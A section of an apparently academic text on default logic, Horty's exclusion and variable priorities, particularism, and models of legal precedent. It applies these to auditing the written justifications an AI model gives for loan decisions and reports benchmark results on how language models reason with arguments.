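Horty represents undercutting and exclusion in the same way, without adding a new kind of defeat. He introduces a predicate Out, where Out(δ) means that default δ is excluded, and lets defaults have conclusions of this form. A default δ is excluded in a scenario *S* if the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in *S* together entail Out(δ). He also changes the definition of triggering so that an excluded default is never triggered. An excluded default therefore cannot be binding or defeat other defaults, because only triggered defaults can.

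The full loan example has three facts, which are the steady income, the missed payments and the payment fault. Its defaults are

- δ₁: steady income → approve
- δ₂: missed payments → do not approve
- δ₃: payment fault → Out(δ₂)

with δ₁ < δ₂ as before. Three defaults give eight scenarios. The two that contain both δ₁ and δ₂ are contradictory, so they entail that every default is excluded, and nothing is binding in them. The other six are as follows.

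| Scenario | Excluded | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defaults | none | δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ | none | δ₁ | δ₂, δ₃ | no |
| δ₁ only | none | δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ | δ₂ | δ₁ | δ₃ | no |
| δ₂ only | none | δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂, δ₃ | no |
| δ₃ only | δ₂ | δ₁, δ₃ | none | none | δ₁, δ₃ | no |
| δ₁ and δ₃ | δ₂ | δ₁, δ₃ | δ₂ | none | δ₁, δ₃ | yes |
| δ₂ and δ₃ | δ₂ | δ₁, δ₃ | δ₁ | none | δ₃ | no |

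Only the scenario with δ₁ and δ₃ contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. A reasoner can also build this scenario up from the facts, so it is proper, and the result is approval. The missed payments still have priority over the income, but this no longer matters because δ₂ isn't triggered and so can't defeat δ₁.

On Horty's definition of a reason, the missed payments are then no longer a reason for refusal. This suits the payment fault but suits Raz's judge less well, because it implies that the judge no longer has a reason for leniency, and so has none to regret setting aside.

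A reason that excludes other reasons can itself be excluded. Horty imagines a drug that makes everything look red, and a second drug that is its antidote. Someone who has taken both can again trust how things look. If it turned out that the payment fault affected only a different branch, a fourth default from that fact to Out(δ₃) would restore the missed payments as a reason, and the bank should refuse. Exclusion can also be circular. If Eric asserts that he is unreliable, his assertion is a reason to disregard itself. Nair and Horty note that Pollock's theory, unlike Horty's, gives an account of this case.

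An analyst can exclude only defaults. If she had put "missed payments imply refusal" among the facts as a strict rule, the fault could not have cancelled it. She therefore has to decide whether a model's statement that applicants who miss payments are bad risks expresses a default or a strict rule. Models are themselves unreliable at making this distinction. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they scored between 59 and 87% when asked whether a generalisation with exceptions supports a conclusion by default, but only 25 to 61% when they had to recognise that the conclusion does not follow deductively.

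It is also better to have a program compute what a model's reasons imply than to ask the model to do it. On the benchmark by Deveci and colleagues, which includes diagnosing defeat and predicting what changes after an update, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fully solved 45% of the problems. Its success rate fell from 57.5% on the five simplest of the fifteen levels to 35% on the five most complex.

### Does strength matter to exclusion?

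Horty now points out an unwelcome consequence of his earlier model of exclusion, which resembles proposals by several other philosophers to treat an excluded reason as something like a reason with a weight of zero. In his model, a reason is excluded when its priority drops below some threshold, so every weaker reason must be excluded too. In the loan example, excluding the missed payments would also exclude the income, which ranks below them, and the bank would have no reason to approve or refuse.

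Horty gives two examples that have the same formal structure but call for different conclusions. In the first, a mathematician says he has proved a conjecture, a more reliable mathematician says she has refuted it, and a third says that the second is too unreliable to trust. Continuing to trust the first would be odd, because he is even less reliable than the second. In the second example, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. The soldier should then obey the captain. Horty's definitions give this conclusion for the officers. For cases like the mathematicians', he adds a rule that whatever excludes a default also excludes every weaker one.

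The payment fault is the same kind of case as the officers example, because a software error in collecting payments casts no doubt on payslips. But suppose a model dismissed a credit agency's report as too unreliable, then approved the loan based on an even less reliable source. Horty's basic definitions would allow that approval, so the analyst has to add the extra rule to catch the mistake.

A weaker reason can't rebut a stronger one, and Pollock held that it can't undercut one either. He argued that if a belief is unjustified by some standard, it must also be unjustified by every higher standard. But if a weak undercutting defeater could cancel a strong reason, the belief it supports would be unjustified by a low standard that both meet, yet justified by a higher standard that only the strong reason meets.

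Horty accepts that a weaker reason can cancel a stronger one, and mentions jailhouse informants and the different standards of evidence in law. The example might involve an informant who says that a respectable witness is lying. If the informant's word is admissible, it may be enough to stop us relying on the witness, but if stricter rules of evidence exclude it, the witness's testimony stands. Nair and Horty add that the strength of the two reasons may not matter, because they concern different subjects. When Eric says that Tweety is a bird and the less reliable Rachael says that Eric is untrustworthy, Rachael isn't saying anything about Tweety.

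Horty's position seems right about exclusion in general but risky for a bank. The applicant's word shouldn't automatically cancel the bank's records when it is the only evidence of a payment fault. Horty tentatively suggests protecting a strong default by adding to its conclusion the statement that the default itself is not excluded. By the definitions above, this still leaves a second proper scenario, in which the weaker default excludes the stronger one and keeps it from being triggered, so its added conclusion never takes effect. We can remove this scenario by adding a separate default, stronger than the excluder, whose conclusion is that the records are not excluded.

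### Undercutting in justification logic

Horty thinks it is largely arbitrary whether we call the default or its premise the reason. Pandžić (2019) disagrees in *Reifying Default Reasons in Justification Logic*, and uses a logic in which reasons appear in the formulas themselves. In justification logic, *t* : *F* means that *t* is a reason that justifies *F*. The first version of this logic dealt with mathematical proofs, which nothing can defeat, so Pandžić adds defaults, which build new reasons from old ones. Someone who has a reason *t* for *F* can combine it with a term *u*, which stands for the step from *F* to *G* that Pandžić calls a warrant. The combination, written *u* · *t*, gives her a defeasible reason for *G*, provided that this is consistent with what she already accepts.

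This lets us state exactly what an undercutting defeater attacks. Let *t* be the bank's record of the missed payments and *u* the reason for the step from missed payments to refusal, so that *u* · *t* is a reason for refusal. The payment fault is a reason for the formula ¬[*u* : (missed payments → refuse)]. This formula means that *u* doesn't justify the step, which is consistent with the applicant having missed payments and with the bank being right to refuse her.

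Reiter's original default logic can imitate undercutting, but only if the rule mentions the exception. In Pandžić's example, a strong crosswind is by default a reason to conclude that a KLM flight is late, and the availability of another runway undercuts that reason. In Reiter's logic, the crosswind rule must include the condition that no other runway is available. In Pandžić's logic, as in Horty's, the rule can stay as it is, and a separate default handles the exception.

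The logic in Pandžić (2018), *A logic of default justifications*, is useful for checking justifications mainly because it records how the reasoner reached each conclusion. Approval because of the income and approval because of a guarantor are different formulas, whereas in Horty's logic both add the same statement to an extension. The disadvantage is that Pandžić's logic has no priorities. If there was no payment fault, the income and the missed payments support incompatible conclusions, and the logic cannot express the claim in the model's justification that the missed payments outweigh the income.

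### Priorities as conclusions

Horty's logic includes priorities among reasons and lets a reasoner argue about them. People often argue this way, especially in law, when they give reasons for taking one consideration more seriously than another. Pollock, like many others, took the strength of a reason as fixed. Horty's treatment builds on Thomas Gordon's 1993 work on legal reasoning.

In a variable priority theory, statements such as δ₁ < δ₂ can be facts or conclusions of defaults. The facts also include the axioms that no two defaults can each have priority over the other, and that if δ₁ < δ₂ and δ₂ < δ₃, then δ₁ < δ₃. Each scenario determines its own ordering, made up of the priority statements that follow from the facts and the conclusions of its defaults. A scenario is proper if it passes the earlier test under that ordering. As before, we guess a scenario and then check it, so the definition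 is not circular. The only difference is that the guess now includes the priorities.

Suppose that there was no payment fault, and that the bank's guidance conflicts. The branch manual ranks missed payments above income, while a circular from head office ranks income above missed payments. Keep δ₁ and δ₂, drop the fixed priority between them, and add

- δ₄: branch manual → δ₁ < δ₂
- δ₅: head office circular → δ₂ < δ₁
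- δ₆: head office outranks the branch → δ₄ < δ₅

The only proper scenario contains δ₁, δ₅ and δ₆. Its ordering ranks the circular above the manual and the income above the missed payments, so δ₄ and δ₂ are defeated and the bank approves the loan. A reasoner who relied on δ₂, δ₄ and δ₆ instead would fail the check, because δ₆ ranks the circular above the manual, so the circular defeats δ₄. If head office withdrew its circular, δ₅ would no longer be triggered and the bank would refuse the same applicant. The example has the structure of Horty's extended Nixon diamond, in which further defaults settle whether Nixon's being a Quaker counts for more than his being a Republican.

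Variable priorities can also represent weakening. If the fault explains only two of the nine missed payments, the analyst can replace the exclusion with a default from "the fault explains some of the missed payments" to δ₂ < δ₁. The applicant's record then remains a reason for refusal, but the income takes priority.

### Holism and particularism

Exclusion and variable priorities both make the force of a reason depend on the circumstances. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that all reasons are like this, a view known as holism. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I learn that you stole it from a library. A fact that normally supports a conclusion can even count against it. If I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe that it is blue.

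Dancy argues from holism to particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on general principles. A principle such as "breaking promises is wrong" is supposed to identify a feature that always counts the same way. If features don't always count the same way, such principles are false, and a good moral judge must look at each case individually.

Horty replies that we should expect holism if general principles are defaults. Three defaults are enough for the drug example. The first leads from looking red to being red, the second from looking red after taking the drug to being blue, and the third from having taken the drug to excluding the first default. Looking red is then a reason to conclude that the object is red only if I haven't taken the drug. If I have, I should conclude that it is blue. The principles are the same in both cases. Dancy's inference fails because a default is not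 a claim that its premise always counts the same way.

Exclusion alone explains only how a feature stops counting as a reason, as with the stolen book. To explain how a feature can come to support the opposite conclusion, the theory needs another default whose premise includes the drug. A particularist can object that this misidentifies the reason. Dancy distinguishes reasons from the conditions that enable them to be reasons, and would say that the reason to believe the object is blue is just that it looks red, while the drug is an enabling condition. On Horty's definition, the reason includes both. The two accounts reach the same conclusions, so the objection doesn't rescue the argument against principles, but it affects what we would expect a complete justification to mention.

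A better reply for particularists is that Horty shows only that principles *could* produce such shifts. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes their position as the view that no finite statement can capture when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a situation combine. If that is true, any list of defaults and excluders will be incomplete. Horty's logic can't refute this view, since it takes the defaults as given. But particularists need a separate argument for it, because holism doesn't establish it.

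Dancy makes one concession to general principles, which is that some considerations are default reasons. These count in a particular direction unless something prevents it. Without them, causing pain would have the same status as the colour of one's shoelaces, since either might matter in the right circumstances. McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from other reasons either are implausible or fail to restore the difference between pain and shoelaces. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, examines the proposal that default reasons rest on expectations about what is normal, and concludes that it cannot uniquely support particularism. Someone who believes in principles can accept default reasons just as easily, as McKeever and Ridge do. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book *Principled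 Ethics* describes its "default principles" as hedged principles.

The same dispute arises on a smaller scale when someone checks a model. Suppose the model approves one loan on the grounds that the applicant has a steady income, and refuses another applicant who has an equally steady income and no missed payments. The refusal alone does not show that income was never a reason, because the second applicant's employer may have announced that it is closing, which would cancel past wages as evidence of future ones. The justification for the first loan could then be entirely true.

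Without a limit on this defence, an analyst could save any justification by supposing that something cancelled the reason. She should have to point to a fact in the second application that also cancels income as a reason in other applications where that fact appears. If she needs a different excluder for every case that goes wrong, the model's decisions may work the way particularists describe, and the justification doesn't help her predict the next one.

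A model may also acknowledge that something has cancelled a reason without changing its answer. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine language models conversations in which new evidence arrived turn by turn. Nearly all the models tended to accept evidence that agreed with their earlier conclusion and resist evidence against it, and several correctly said that an update weakened their conclusion but did not revise it. Such a model might write that the payment fault cancels the missed payments and still refuse the loan. Since the reasons it gave support approval, either it had another reason for refusing or the cancellation it described had no effect on its decision.

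## Reading priorities off past decisions

Many justifications give reasons on both sides without ranking them, but an analyst can often infer the ranking from the decision. If a model refuses an applicant who has a steady income and missed payments, and gives the missed payments as its reason, it has treated them as the stronger reason. Common-law judges read earlier judgments in a similar way, and Horty's reason model of precedent formalises this practice. An analyst can use the model of precedent to compare the reasons a system gives in different cases.

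### The reason model

Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets out the standard definitions. A factor is a fact that bears on the decision and favours one side. A reason is a set of factors that all favour the same side. A case has three parts:

- *X*, the factors present;
- *s*, the outcome;
- *R*, the reason given for the outcome, made up of factors in *X* that favour *s*.

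A case base is a set of decided cases.

A decision implies that its stated reason outranks every opposing reason present in the case. A case with factors *X*, outcome *s* and stated reason *R* implies *U* < *V*, meaning that *V* outranks *U*, if *U* consists of factors in *X* that oppose *s*, and *V* consists of factors that favour *s* and includes all of *R*. This definition assumes that adding a factor to a reason never weakens it, which isn't always true when reasons combine. A case base is inconsistent if it implies both *U* < *V* and *V* < *U* for some pair of reasons.

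In Mullins's example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's crocodile. The crocodile is restrained by a leash or cage, but the court finds no discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. A later passenger has a dog that is also restrained and also a risk, but it is her assistance animal. The court can't use the dog's restraint as its reason to decide for her, since the crocodile case ranked the risk above restraint. It can still distinguish the precedent, as lawyers call it, by deciding for her on the ground that the dog is an assistance animal, a factor the crocodile case didn't include.

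The same reasoning applies to loans. One applicant has a steady income and missed payments, and the model rejects the application because of the missed payments. This implies {income} < {missed payments}. A second applicant has the same two factors but also owns a house, and the model approves the application. The reason the model gives for the approval determines whether the two decisions are consistent.

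| Reason given for approval | Priorities implied | Consistent with the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| income | {missed payments} < {income} and {missed payments} < {income, house} | no |
| income and house | {missed payments} < {income, house} | yes |
| house | {missed payments} < {house} and {missed payments} < {income, house} | yes |

If income alone outweighs missed payments, the model should have approved the first applicant too.

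A reason that includes more factors commits the model to less in later cases, so the two consistent reasons have different consequences. Suppose a third applicant owns a house and has missed payments, but has no steady income. If the model approved the second applicant because of the house alone, it can't refuse the third because of the missed payments without contradicting itself. If its reason was the income and the house together, it can decide either way.

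### The result model

Horty also describes a result model, which ignores the stated reason. As *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, it requires an outcome only if an earlier case had that outcome and every difference makes the new case at least as strong for it. The second applicant's house makes the case for refusal weaker than it was for the first applicant, so the result model allows the approval whatever the reason, even income alone. If the AI model had approved the first applicant and refused the second, the decisions would contradict each other under the result model, because the second applicant has everything the first has and a house as well.

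The reason model can also require an outcome where the result model doesn't. Suppose an AI system refuses an applicant with a steady income, missed payments and a short credit history, and gives only the missed payments as its reason. On the reason model, it must also refuse an applicant who differs only in not having a short credit history, because its stated reason implies that missed payments alone outweigh a steady income. The result model leaves the second decision open because the second applicant has one fewer factor in favour of refusal.

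An auditor can use both models. A contradiction under the result model comes from the decisions, so changing the justifications would not remove it. If a contradiction appears only under the reason model, the decisions could be fine and a justification could be wrong.

### Checking a series of decisions

To check a series of AI decisions, the analyst lists the factors and the stated reason for each one, derives the priorities and looks for contradictions. Comparing every pair of opposing reasons would take too long, since ten factors on each side give more than a million pairs. Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, reports a shortcut from Horty's work. A case base is inconsistent exactly when it contains two opposite decisions and the reason given for each was also present in the other case. Checking 300 approvals against 200 refusals this way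 takes 60,000 simple comparisons. In the loan example, the first applicant also had a steady income and the second also had missed payments, so approving the second because of income contradicts the first applicant's refusal. Approving the second for a reason that includes the house would not contradict it, because the first applicant had no house.

If the model weighs reasons in the same way each time, a contradiction shows that the stated reasons can't all be right. The model may have left out a factor that mattered, such as the house, or cited one that didn't. Alternatively, the model may not weigh reasons consistently, which the analyst can investigate by running both applications several times. If the model sometimes approves the first applicant and sometimes refuses, the contradiction may be due to chance.

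Other contradictions come from how the analyst codes a case. Suppose the model approves an applicant because of her income, and its justification excludes her missed payments because of a payment fault. If the analyst leaves the missed payments in the case, the definition gives {missed payments} < {income}, although the justification didn't rank income above missed payments. That priority contradicts the refusal of an applicant who missed payments without such a fault. The standard reason model doesn't represent exclusion, so the analyst has to remove excluded factors from a case before deriving priorities from it.

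Finding that past decisions are consistent is weaker evidence than finding a contradiction. Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022) prove in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* that a case base is consistent exactly when a certain kind of classifier fits it. The classifier assigns "approve", "refuse" or "undecided" to every possible combination of factors. If it approves a combination, it must also approve any that has more factors for approval or fewer against, and likewise for refusals. It must also give the same outcome as each past decision when only the stated reason and the opposing factors are present, because the stated reason is supposed to be enough without the other favourable factors. If the model approved the second applicant because of income alone, the classifier must approve someone with just a steady income and missed payments, which is the application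 the model refused.

Consistency therefore shows that some priority ordering would make all the stated reasons sufficient, but the model may not decide by that ordering. A model that approves applicants by postcode would pass the consistency check if the reasons it cites happen to fit a single ordering.

An AI system can also make contradictions less likely by citing every factor that supports each decision. Mullins shows that the reason model then imposes the same constraints as the result model. The system contradicts itself only if its decisions would conflict whatever reasons it gave. A record without contradictions is therefore more informative when the stated reasons cite few factors.

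Later revisions of a justification cause a similar problem. Courts sometimes treat an earlier judgment as depending on facts that the original court didn't cite, which Mullins calls restrictive reinterpretation. A model could remove the contradiction in the same way, by changing its stated reason for approving the second applicant to the income and the house together. It would then be withdrawing its claim that income outranks missed payments. Horty regards such a move in court as overruling the precedent. Mullins calls it constrained overruling, because the new reason must still fit the facts and outcome of the old case. An auditor should keep the original justification on record, because if the revision is correct, the model's first account of its reasons was wrong.

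### How language models handle legal factors

Much of the research on language models and precedent uses CATO, a program from the 1990s for teaching legal argument. It describes American trade-secret disputes with 26 factors, such as the defendant bribing an employee or the plaintiff taking no security measures.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, used these factors to build artificial pairs of cases, each with a precedent and a new case that had four factors apiece. They gave six language models three tasks with 253 problems each, and a program computed the correct answers. The first task was to list the differences that weaken the analogy with the precedent, and every model scored 100%. The second was to judge whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a given difference, using a diagram that linked factors to broader legal concerns. For example,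 a lawyer can downplay the absence of one factor if another supports the same concern. The five models that reason before answering scored between 65% and 92% on this task. The third task was to find all the differences that a lawyer could emphasise but not downplay, and the same five models scored between 11% and 34%.

An answer to the third task counted only if the whole list was correct, so small errors add up, but this doesn't fully explain the drop. GPT-5 had the best score on the second task, 92%. Two cases with four factors each can differ in at most eight relevant ways, and eight independent judgements at 92% accuracy would all be right about half the time. The models date from 2025, so the scores may understate what current models can do. In any case, the consistency check needs only the sort of comparison in the first task, which an ordinary program can also make.

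Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tested whether it helps to give part of a language model's work to a program. They used synthetic credit card applications with ten possible factors, five favoring each side. In each test, the system received ten past decisions written in prose and had to decide new applications with six to ten factors. The language model did everything in one method, while in the other it only identified the relevant past cases and their factors, and a formal argumentation method, different from Horty's, computed the outcome.

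With GPT-4o and all ten factors, the combined method was right in 98% of tests when refusal was the default outcome and 96% when approval was. The language model alone scored at best 28% and 80%, respectively. With six factors, the combined method scored 24% and 46%, worse than the language model alone, which scored between 54% and 64%.

The comparison favours the combined method, because the researchers defined the right answer as whatever the formal method would give with the correct factors. The ten-factor applications also made the combined method's task easier. A past case was relevant if the new application had all of that case's factors, so every past case was relevant to an application with all ten. With fewer factors, the models too often classified irrelevant cases as relevant. Even for relevant cases, they extracted the factors correctly only about 80% of the time. Errors at that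 rate could produce many false contradictions in a consistency check, so someone should reread the original texts before attributing a contradiction to the audited model.

Identifying a factor in a text is also different from representing it internally. Zhang and Ashley (2026) studied internal representation in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, using nearly 8,000 short generated passages, most written to express one of the 26 factors and the rest to express none. They ran these through three small open models and trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the models' activations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random passage with the factor above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance. The best AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model.

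Zhang and Ashley then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features. The best single feature for each factor gave an AUC between 0.86 and 1.00. Five selected features gave an average AUC of about 0.99 at each model's middle sampled layer, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random features.

These results show that the activations contain information about the factors, but not that the models have the legal concepts. A classifier that used only words and pairs of adjacent words also had near-perfect scores, so the activations may mainly reflect wording. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single detector of both whether the information *could* be reverse-engineered and whether the defendant *had* reverse-engineered it. Zhang and Ashley also did not test whether changing these features changes what a model writes.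 Their study therefore does not show whether the models use the factors in their decisions, or how they rank them.

### Factors that come in degrees

One objection is that real factors come in degrees. If an analyst treats "missed payments" as a single factor, a model's decisions may appear inconsistent when it refuses one applicant because of nine missed payments and approves another despite one missed payment.

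The formal reply is to replace such factors with dimensions, which are ordered ranges of values. This is straightforward for the result model, under which an AI system that refuses an applicant with two missed payments must also refuse an otherwise identical applicant with nine.

The reason model is harder to extend. Suppose an AI system refuses an applicant with five missed payments and says that three would have been enough for refusal. It then approves an otherwise identical applicant with four, "because there were only four". That reason didn't apply to the first applicant, so there is no formal contradiction, and the earlier claim about three missed payments doesn't constrain the second decision. Horty responds to difficulties of this kind by refining the priority ordering. Prakken's *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (2021) criticises the versions proposed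 by Horty and Adam Rigoni, and offers one that can express less but is arguably easier to apply.

For an audit, it may be enough to choose thresholds before looking at the decisions. The analyst could treat "at least one missed payment" and "at least three missed payments" as separate factors. Applicants with four and five missed payments then have the same factors, so the difference between them can't resolve a contradiction in the model's decisions. But the analyst may miss a threshold that the model uses.

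### Precedents that conflict

Another objection is that courts tolerate inconsistency. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) points out that real case bases may be inconsistent. The original reason model permits a decision only if the case base is consistent afterwards, so it permits no decision if the case base is already inconsistent.

Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision should add no new inconsistency. She proves that this rule always permits at least one decision and never gives a court conflicting obligations. One of her examples concerns people who want to move their tax domicile abroad. Mr A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only a month there, and he lost because of the short stay. Mrs B had the same two factors and a foreign bank account, and she won because of her job. These decisions contradict each other. Mr C has the job and the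 short stay, and also owns a house in his home country. He must lose, because Mr A's case shows that the job doesn't outweigh the short stay, and Mrs B's case doesn't support a win for him, since she had no house at home.

Di Florio and colleagues instead use the hierarchy of courts and the dates of decisions to resolve conflicts. They also set aside overruled decisions and those made in ignorance of a binding precedent. A bank could similarly rank its credit committee's rulings above a model's decisions, and set aside any that the model made without the current lending policy in its input.

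These proposals are rules for how a court should decide the next case, whereas an auditor wants to know whether the reasons already given are true. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty describes courts as gradually building a shared ordering of reasons. Many judges contribute, so two judgments can conflict even if both judges reported their reasons accurately. Differences between judges can't explain a conflict when the same model made both decisions under the same instructions. The auditor should therefore group decisions by model version and instructions, and investigate contradictions within each group. Canavotto's rule is still useful because it identifies which later decisions add contradictions to those the auditor has already found.

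## Turning a written justification into a formal theory

To compare decisions in this way, an analyst must first turn each written justification into facts, reasons and priorities. The result is a reconstructed theory, which is the default theory the analyst builds from the text. In the loan example so far, the defaults were already stated and ranked. Most justifications leave out much of this information, so the analyst has to supply it, and she can often do so in more than one way.

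### One paragraph, two theories

Suppose a model writes:

> The applicant has been in the same job for six years, and her income is steady. She missed three payments in March, but the bank's payment system was faulty that month. On balance, I recommend approval.

The analyst first splits the text into five separate claims: the applicant has had one job for six years, her income is steady, she missed payments, the payment system was faulty, and the bank should approve the loan.

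She then marks the facts and the conclusion. Approval is clearly the conclusion, and the missed payments and the fault are facts. The steady income is less clear, because the model might be inferring it from the six years in one job. Since the model wrote "and" rather than "so", she records both as facts. If it had written "so", she would have added a default from the job to the income, and the justification would have contained a chain, which brings in the complications of the order puzzle.

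Next she supplies the rule that links each fact to what it supports. The model never wrote that a steady income favours approval or that missed payments count against it, but without such rules the facts have no bearing on the decision. Arguments normally leave some premises unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspaper columns, language models and other sources, and found that on average about 41% of the premises were implicit.

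The analyst also has to decide how general each rule should be. As with reasons in the precedent model, a default based on "steady income and six years in the same job" commits the model to less than one based on "steady income" alone. A rule can be too general. In an example from Ryu and colleagues, a careless translator turns the claim that one medicine relieves colds into the claim that all medicines do.

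The fourth step is to classify the conflicts. The income and the missed payments support opposite conclusions, which is rebutting. The model's "but" shows that the fault affects how the missed payments count, but not in what way. The fault may cancel them as a reason, which is undercutting. Or it may only make them less serious, so that they still count against the applicant but her income outweighs them. "On balance" suggests the weaker reading, since there would be nothing to balance if the missed payments didn't count.

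Finally, the analyst records the priorities. The model's justification doesn't include a general ranking of income and missed payments. She needs no priority if the fault cancels the missed payments as a reason, but if it only weakens them, she needs a default that gives income priority when there was a fault.

Both readings therefore share the earlier defaults δ₁ (steady income → approve) and δ₂ (missed payments → do not approve), and neither default has a fixed priority over the other.

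The cancelling theory adds a default from the payment fault to Out(δ₂), and the weakening theory adds one from the same fault to δ₂ < δ₁. Each theory has a single proper scenario, in which the bank approves the loan, but the two theories give different results for other applicants.

| Applicant | Cancelling theory | Weakening theory |
|---|---|---|
| steady income, missed payments, fault | approve | approve |
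| steady income, missed payments, no fault | approve or refuse | approve or refuse |
| no steady income, missed payments, fault | no conclusion | refuse |

Taking the income out of the application separates these two theories. Taking out the fault is the obvious way to find out what the fault does, but it doesn't separate them, because each theory then has one proper scenario for approval and another for refusal.

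An auditor should keep both theories until there is a reason other than their quality to choose one, rather than pick the reading that makes the argument strongest, as a polite debater would.

### Argument graphs

Most software for this kind of reasoning works with arguments instead of scenarios. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the basic structure, which is a set of arguments and a record of which arguments defeat which. It can be drawn as a graph with an arrow for each defeat. In Dung's theory, the arrows, not the content of the arguments, determine which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together.

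The most cautious standard is grounded acceptance. We first accept every argument that nothing defeats and reject every argument that an accepted one defeats. We then accept any argument whose defeaters have all been rejected, and repeat both steps until nothing changes. In the cancelling theory, the argument from income and the argument from missed payments defeat each other, because neither has priority. The argument from the fault also defeats the argument from missed payments. Nothing defeats the argument from the fault, so we accept it and reject the argument from missed payments. The argument from income then has no defeaters left, so we accept it too and conclude that the bank should approve the loan.

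Dung's theory doesn't explain where the arguments come from. Modgil and Prakken's *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation* describes in detail a framework, ASPIC+, that builds them from premises by applying strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which are much like defaults. ASPIC+ allows three kinds of attack, which the paper illustrates with one story. You believe that John was in Holland Park this morning, and conclude that he was in London. Jan tells you that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. This undermines your argument by attacking its premise. You reply that you saw John in the park while jogging. "John was in Holland Park" is now a conclusion that you draw from what you saw, so Jan's report rebuts it. You then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and that Jan is his friend. Jan has a reason to lie, which undercuts the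 step from his report to the conclusion that John was in Amsterdam.

Jan's report changed from an underminer to a rebutter only because you spelled out more of your argument. The same kind of change can happen when an analyst translates a justification into a formal theory. In the earlier example, a failure to record payments undermined the premise that the applicant missed them. If the analyst instead takes only the contents of the bank's files as premises and infers from them that the applicant missed payments, the same failure undercuts that inference. The analyst should therefore decide how far back to trace the argument before classifying the conflicts.

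In ASPIC+, an undermining or rebutting attack fails if the argument it attacks is stronger, but an undercutting attack always succeeds, much as a weak reason can exclude a strong one in Horty's logic. The user can choose to compare arguments that contain several steps by their last links or by their weakest links.

*Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015) connects ASPIC+ to default logic. With a suitable ordering of arguments, the conclusions of the justified arguments are exactly the extensions of a prioritised default logic by Gerhard Brewka. *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities* (2016) extends the comparison to defaults that are only partly ranked. Brewka's logic applies the highest-ranking available default at each step, as Greedy does in the order puzzle. An analyst who wants results closer to Horty's should therefore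 compare arguments by their last links.

Grounded acceptance is also more cautious than accepting whatever holds in every extension. It rejects floating conclusions, such as the yacht buyer's inheritance, because the arguments for them defeat each other. But it always gives exactly one result. For the bank branch whose theory had no proper scenario, it accepts neither approval nor refusal.

### How well language models do the work

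ArgGYM, the benchmark by Deveci and colleagues, divides reasoning in ASPIC+ into twelve tasks with 120 problems each. In six tasks, a model has to write or analyse a theory, and in the rest it has to change a theory to produce a given result, for example by adding a counterargument. A program checks the answers, and a separately written program agreed with it on the status of every claim. An answer is counted as correct only if all of it is right.

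Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall score, 82.4%. The table compares it with two other models on the six writing and analysis tasks.

| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| write a theory from a description | 99.2% | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| trace the support for an accepted claim | 85.8% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| find out why a claim fails | 57.5% | 50.8% | 39.2% |
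| give the status of several claims | 61.7% | 34.2% | 35.8% |
| apply a named standard of acceptance | 98.3% | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| predict what an update changes | 86.7% | 46.7% | 15.0% |

The first row doesn't show that the translation problem is solved, because the descriptions come from sentence templates that express every rule, conflict and preference. Gemini's score shows that it can write correct ASPIC+ when the text leaves nothing out, but not that it would notice the two readings of the loan paragraph. The scoring might not reveal whether it had noticed them either, because a theory passes if it gives the right status to every statement in the reference theory. If income outweighs the missed payments in the reference theory, a theory in which the fault cancels them could also pass.

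Auditors need to find out why a claim fails, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 57.5% on this task at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly better, at 60.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash earned 94% of the partial credit, so when it was wrong it usually missed or misidentified only part of the explanation, but that is enough to make an auditor report the wrong reason for a failure.

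As with DeepSeek, other models' scores fell as the problems became more complex. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88% on the five simplest levels and 76% on the five most complex. Qwen3.5 27B gave the status of every claim correctly in 72% of the simplest problems but only 10% of the most complex. Its partial credit fell only from 95% to 84%, because its few mistakes were spread over many problems. Most models also did worse when they had to compare arguments by their weakest links rather than their last links. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72% on weakest-link problems and 93% on last-link problems.

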